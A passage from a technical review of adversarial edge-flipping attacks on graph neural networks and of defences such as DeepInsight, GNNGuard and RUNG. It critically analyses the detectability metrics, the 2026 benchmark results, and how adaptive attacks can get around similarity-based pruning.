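$$\mathrm{DAC} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t \left| r_G - r_{G'_t} \right|}{r_G}$$

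Here $G$ is the clean graph and $G'_t$ is the graph after the attack on target $t$. (For a graph with a negative $r_G$, the printed formula gives a negative result, so the denominator is presumably meant to be an absolute value.)

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct attack** | | | | |
| GradArgmax | 0.079 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 | – |
| Nettack | 0.032 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 | – |
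| SGA | 0.034 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0000025 |
| **Influence attack** | | | | |
| GradArgmax | 0.017 | 0.0011 | 0.00092 | – |
| Nettack | 0.016 | 0.00094 | 0.00081 | – |
| SGA | 0.017 | 0.0010 | 0.00087 | 0.0000019 |

Direct SGA thus changed Cora's coefficient by an average of 0.17% of its clean value. Nettack always has the lowest DAC, as its degree test would suggest, but SGA's DAC is almost as low without such a test.

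An attack with a small DAC can still be easy to detect. DAC covers the whole graph, and an average attack on Cora flips about four edges in a graph of 5,069, so it could hardly change the coefficient. But a direct attack that only adds edges doubles the target's degree, because the budget equals that degree. DAC also ignores node features. Comparing the words of the linked nodes immediately exposes the two edges Nettack adds to node 200, whatever their effect on the degree distribution.

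The DAC values also aren't comparable between graphs. SGA's DAC is 20 times as high on Citeseer as on Cora, perhaps because Citeseer's clean coefficient is closer to zero and dividing by it inflates the result. Each attack starts from the clean graph, so the figures don't cover an attacker who changes the same graph to attack hundreds of targets.

### Detecting attacked nodes from the links around them

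Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, look for traces close to the target instead. They describe each node by 17 numbers that don't involve its features. Six concern the node itself, including its degree, betweenness centrality and clustering coefficient, which is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. The other 11 describe the subgraph within two steps of the node, including its number of nodes and its percentage of leaf nodes, which have a single link. They then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to distinguish attacked nodes from clean ones.

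They tested Nettack, GradArgmax limited to two deletions, and Meta Attack, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. These are the detector's accuracies in percent:

| | Citeseer | Cora | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 81.9 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 83.1 |
| Meta Attack | 91.9 | 97.1 | 96.9 | – |
| GradArgmax | 97.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |

Using only the four most informative attributes gave accuracies within two percentage points of these. Betweenness centrality was the most informative attribute for Nettack on the citation graphs. Nettack gave targets more neighbours, most of which had few links of their own. On the denser Polblogs, where such nodes are scarcer, it tended to link targets to nodes that already shared neighbours with them.

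GradArgmax was easy to detect because its two deletions left most of the successfully attacked citation nodes with no links. On Polblogs it succeeded on fewer than 10% of targets, so the 98.4% applies to a small and unusual group.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested only on successful attacks, which probably makes detection easier. The accuracies are also a poor guide to how common false alarms would be in practice. If half of the samples were attacked nodes, the reported accuracy and precision for Nettack on Cora imply that the detector catches about 85% of attacked nodes and wrongly flags about 20% of clean ones. If only one node in 100 were attacked, about 96% of the flagged nodes would be false alarms.

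The experiments don't include FGA, IG-FGSM or SGA. Zhu and colleagues explain Nettack's preference for low-degree neighbours with the same two-step weights that appear in SGA's logit gap, so SGA's direct attacks may well leave similar traces. However, we can't infer a detection rate for SGA from this, because SGA estimates the effect of each flip differently from Nettack and has no degree test.

### How GNNGuard and RUNG reduce an edge's influence

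Newer defences build the check into the model. In each layer, GNNGuard weights every edge by the similarity of the nodes it joins, on the assumption that similar nodes are more likely to be linked. It then prunes edges with low weights. Abrupt changes between layers could make training unstable, so each layer keeps a partial memory of the pruned graph from the layer before.

RUNG changes the averaging itself. A plain average is the value that minimises the sum of squared differences from the neighbours, so the pull of a neighbour grows with its distance. Minimising absolute differences instead makes every neighbour pull equally hard. That limits a single outlier, but several added neighbours can still shift the result together. RUNG uses a minimax concave penalty, whose pull weakens with distance and then disappears. In its standard form, with a cutoff $\gamma$, the pull at distance $x$ is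 $1 - x/\gamma$ up to the cutoff and zero beyond it. With $\gamma = 2$:

| Distance from the neighbour | Squared difference | Absolute difference | Minimax concave penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the averaging example used for FGA, the target has a score of −1 and the attack adds nodes with scores of +2 and +1. The added nodes are three and two units from the target, so neither would influence it, while the neighbour at −0.5 would keep three quarters of its maximum influence. RUNG applies this idea to feature vectors and solves the resulting problem iteratively, which is slow. Training on Cora took about 131 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for GNNGuard.

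### Defended victims in the 2026 benchmark

GNNGuard was by far the most effective defence on the three citation graphs. After one flip, its misclassification rate across all seven attacks averaged 5.01% under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. An undefended GCN averaged about 28% and 30%. Here are GNNGuard's rates for individual attacks, in percent, first for evasion and then for poisoning:

| | L1D-RND | FGA | SGA | Nettack |
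|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 6.3, 6.9 | 6.7, 7.5 | 8.4, 9.6 | 6.8, 7.5 |
| Citeseer | 4.7, 4.8 | 3.3, 4.4 | 4.0, 4.8 | 4.7, 6.0 |
| Pubmed | 6.5, 6.5 | 3.6, 4.8 | 3.5, 4.9 | 2.9, 4.4 |

FGA's evasion rate on Cora fell from 27.9% on the undefended GCN to 6.7%, and SGA's from 26.3% to 8.4%. Most of the remaining differences between attacks are too small to rank them. On Pubmed, L1D-RND, the baseline that uses no gradients, did better than all six published attacks. GNNGuard also protected less well against more flips, with the average attack success rate, evasion and poisoning combined, rising from 5.5% after one flip to 17.6% after five.

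The baseline also did well against other defences. In a comparison of three defended victim models on three graphs at five budgets, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Much of this may come from its results against GRAND, where it had the highest rate in 26 of 30 settings. GRAND is a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the graph and rewards consistent predictions.

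Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences may be designed for optimised attacks and so miss simpler changes. Alternatively, gradient attacks guided by an undefended surrogate may pick the dissimilar nodes that a defence filters out, while the baseline sometimes links the target to a node similar enough for the defence to keep the edge. Neither explanation covers every defence, because the baseline was the weakest attack against GCN-Jaccard.

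With an average rank of 2.47, FGA was the strongest attack on ElasticGNN, a defence that tolerates large differences between some linked nodes. This result, from the benchmark's appendix, contradicts the main text's claim that FGA performs poorly against all defended models.

Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence on the heterophilous graphs. Leaving aside GNNGuard's result on Chameleon, their one-flip averages support this under evasion but not under poisoning. There, GRAND misclassified 9.5% of targets on Squirrel and 4.8% on Chameleon, compared with 13.6% and 12.3% for RUNG. The table sets RUNG's one-flip rates for FGA and SGA next to those of an undefended GCN, in percent:

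| | GCN: evasion | GCN: poisoning | RUNG: evasion | RUNG: poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel, FGA | 62.4 | 63.9 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Squirrel, SGA | 52.0 | 53.5 | 2.7 | 18.4 |
| Chameleon, FGA | 62.4 | 66.4 | 0.9 | 16.4 |
| Chameleon, SGA | 45.5 | 51.5 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

Ngo and colleagues also write that RUNG reduces most attack rates to 2%, but this again holds only under evasion. Retraining itself may account for some of the higher rates under poisoning, since even the baseline rose from about 2% to 11–12%.

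### GNNGuard's zero rate on Chameleon

When GNNGuard defended Chameleon, no attack changed any label at any budget, but only because GNNGuard pruned every edge. It removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and genuine neighbours in a heterophilous graph are often dissimilar. The model was left to classify each page from its own features, which an attacker who can only flip edges cannot change. Retraining doesn't help the attacker, because GNNGuard prunes the added edges too and the model trains on the same data as before.

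The victim model classified all the targets correctly before the attack, so a misclassification rate of zero doesn't show how many other pages the model gets wrong without its edges. Any defence can reach that rate by discarding the graph, which makes accuracy under attack hard to interpret without accuracy on the clean graph. On the citation graphs, GNNGuard must still have been using some edges, because its misclassification rate rose with the attack budget.

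The Jaccard defence would fail in the same way on Polblogs. The blogs have no word features, so Wu and colleagues gave each one a unique identifier as its only feature. Because no two blogs share a feature, the rule would delete all 19,025 links. Wu and colleagues tested the defence only on the two citation graphs.

On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 31.4% of targets. The benchmark reports the same mean and standard deviation for evasion and poisoning, so one pair may be a copying error.

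### Attackers who know the defence

All of these results for defended models are less convincing if the attacks ignored the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) that graph researchers were repeating a mistake from computer vision, where many defences looked strong only because nobody had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence.

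An attacker may need only a small change to get around the Jaccard defence, which is to skip candidates that share no words with the target and choose the best of the rest. The remaining candidates are usually weaker, so the attack needs more flips. In the averaging example, the attacker would need six flips instead of two if only nodes with a score of +0.5 passed the filter. A test with a small budget would then make the defence look reliable, even though six flips would still defeat it.

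Ngo and colleagues acknowledge the issue but exclude attacks built to evade a defence's core mechanism, because they wanted to test a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. PR-BCD gained little from using the defended models' own gradients, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. An edge that a defence prunes completely may have a gradient of zero, which gives the attack no direction for getting past the filter.

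Their setting is reasonable for an attacker with no information about the victim. But GNNGuard and RUNG are published methods, and an attacker who suspects that the victim removes dissimilar neighbours can avoid adding such neighbours without seeing the victim's code. The 5% averages therefore measure how well GNNGuard stops attacks that don't try to evade it. An attack designed for GNNGuard could do considerably better.
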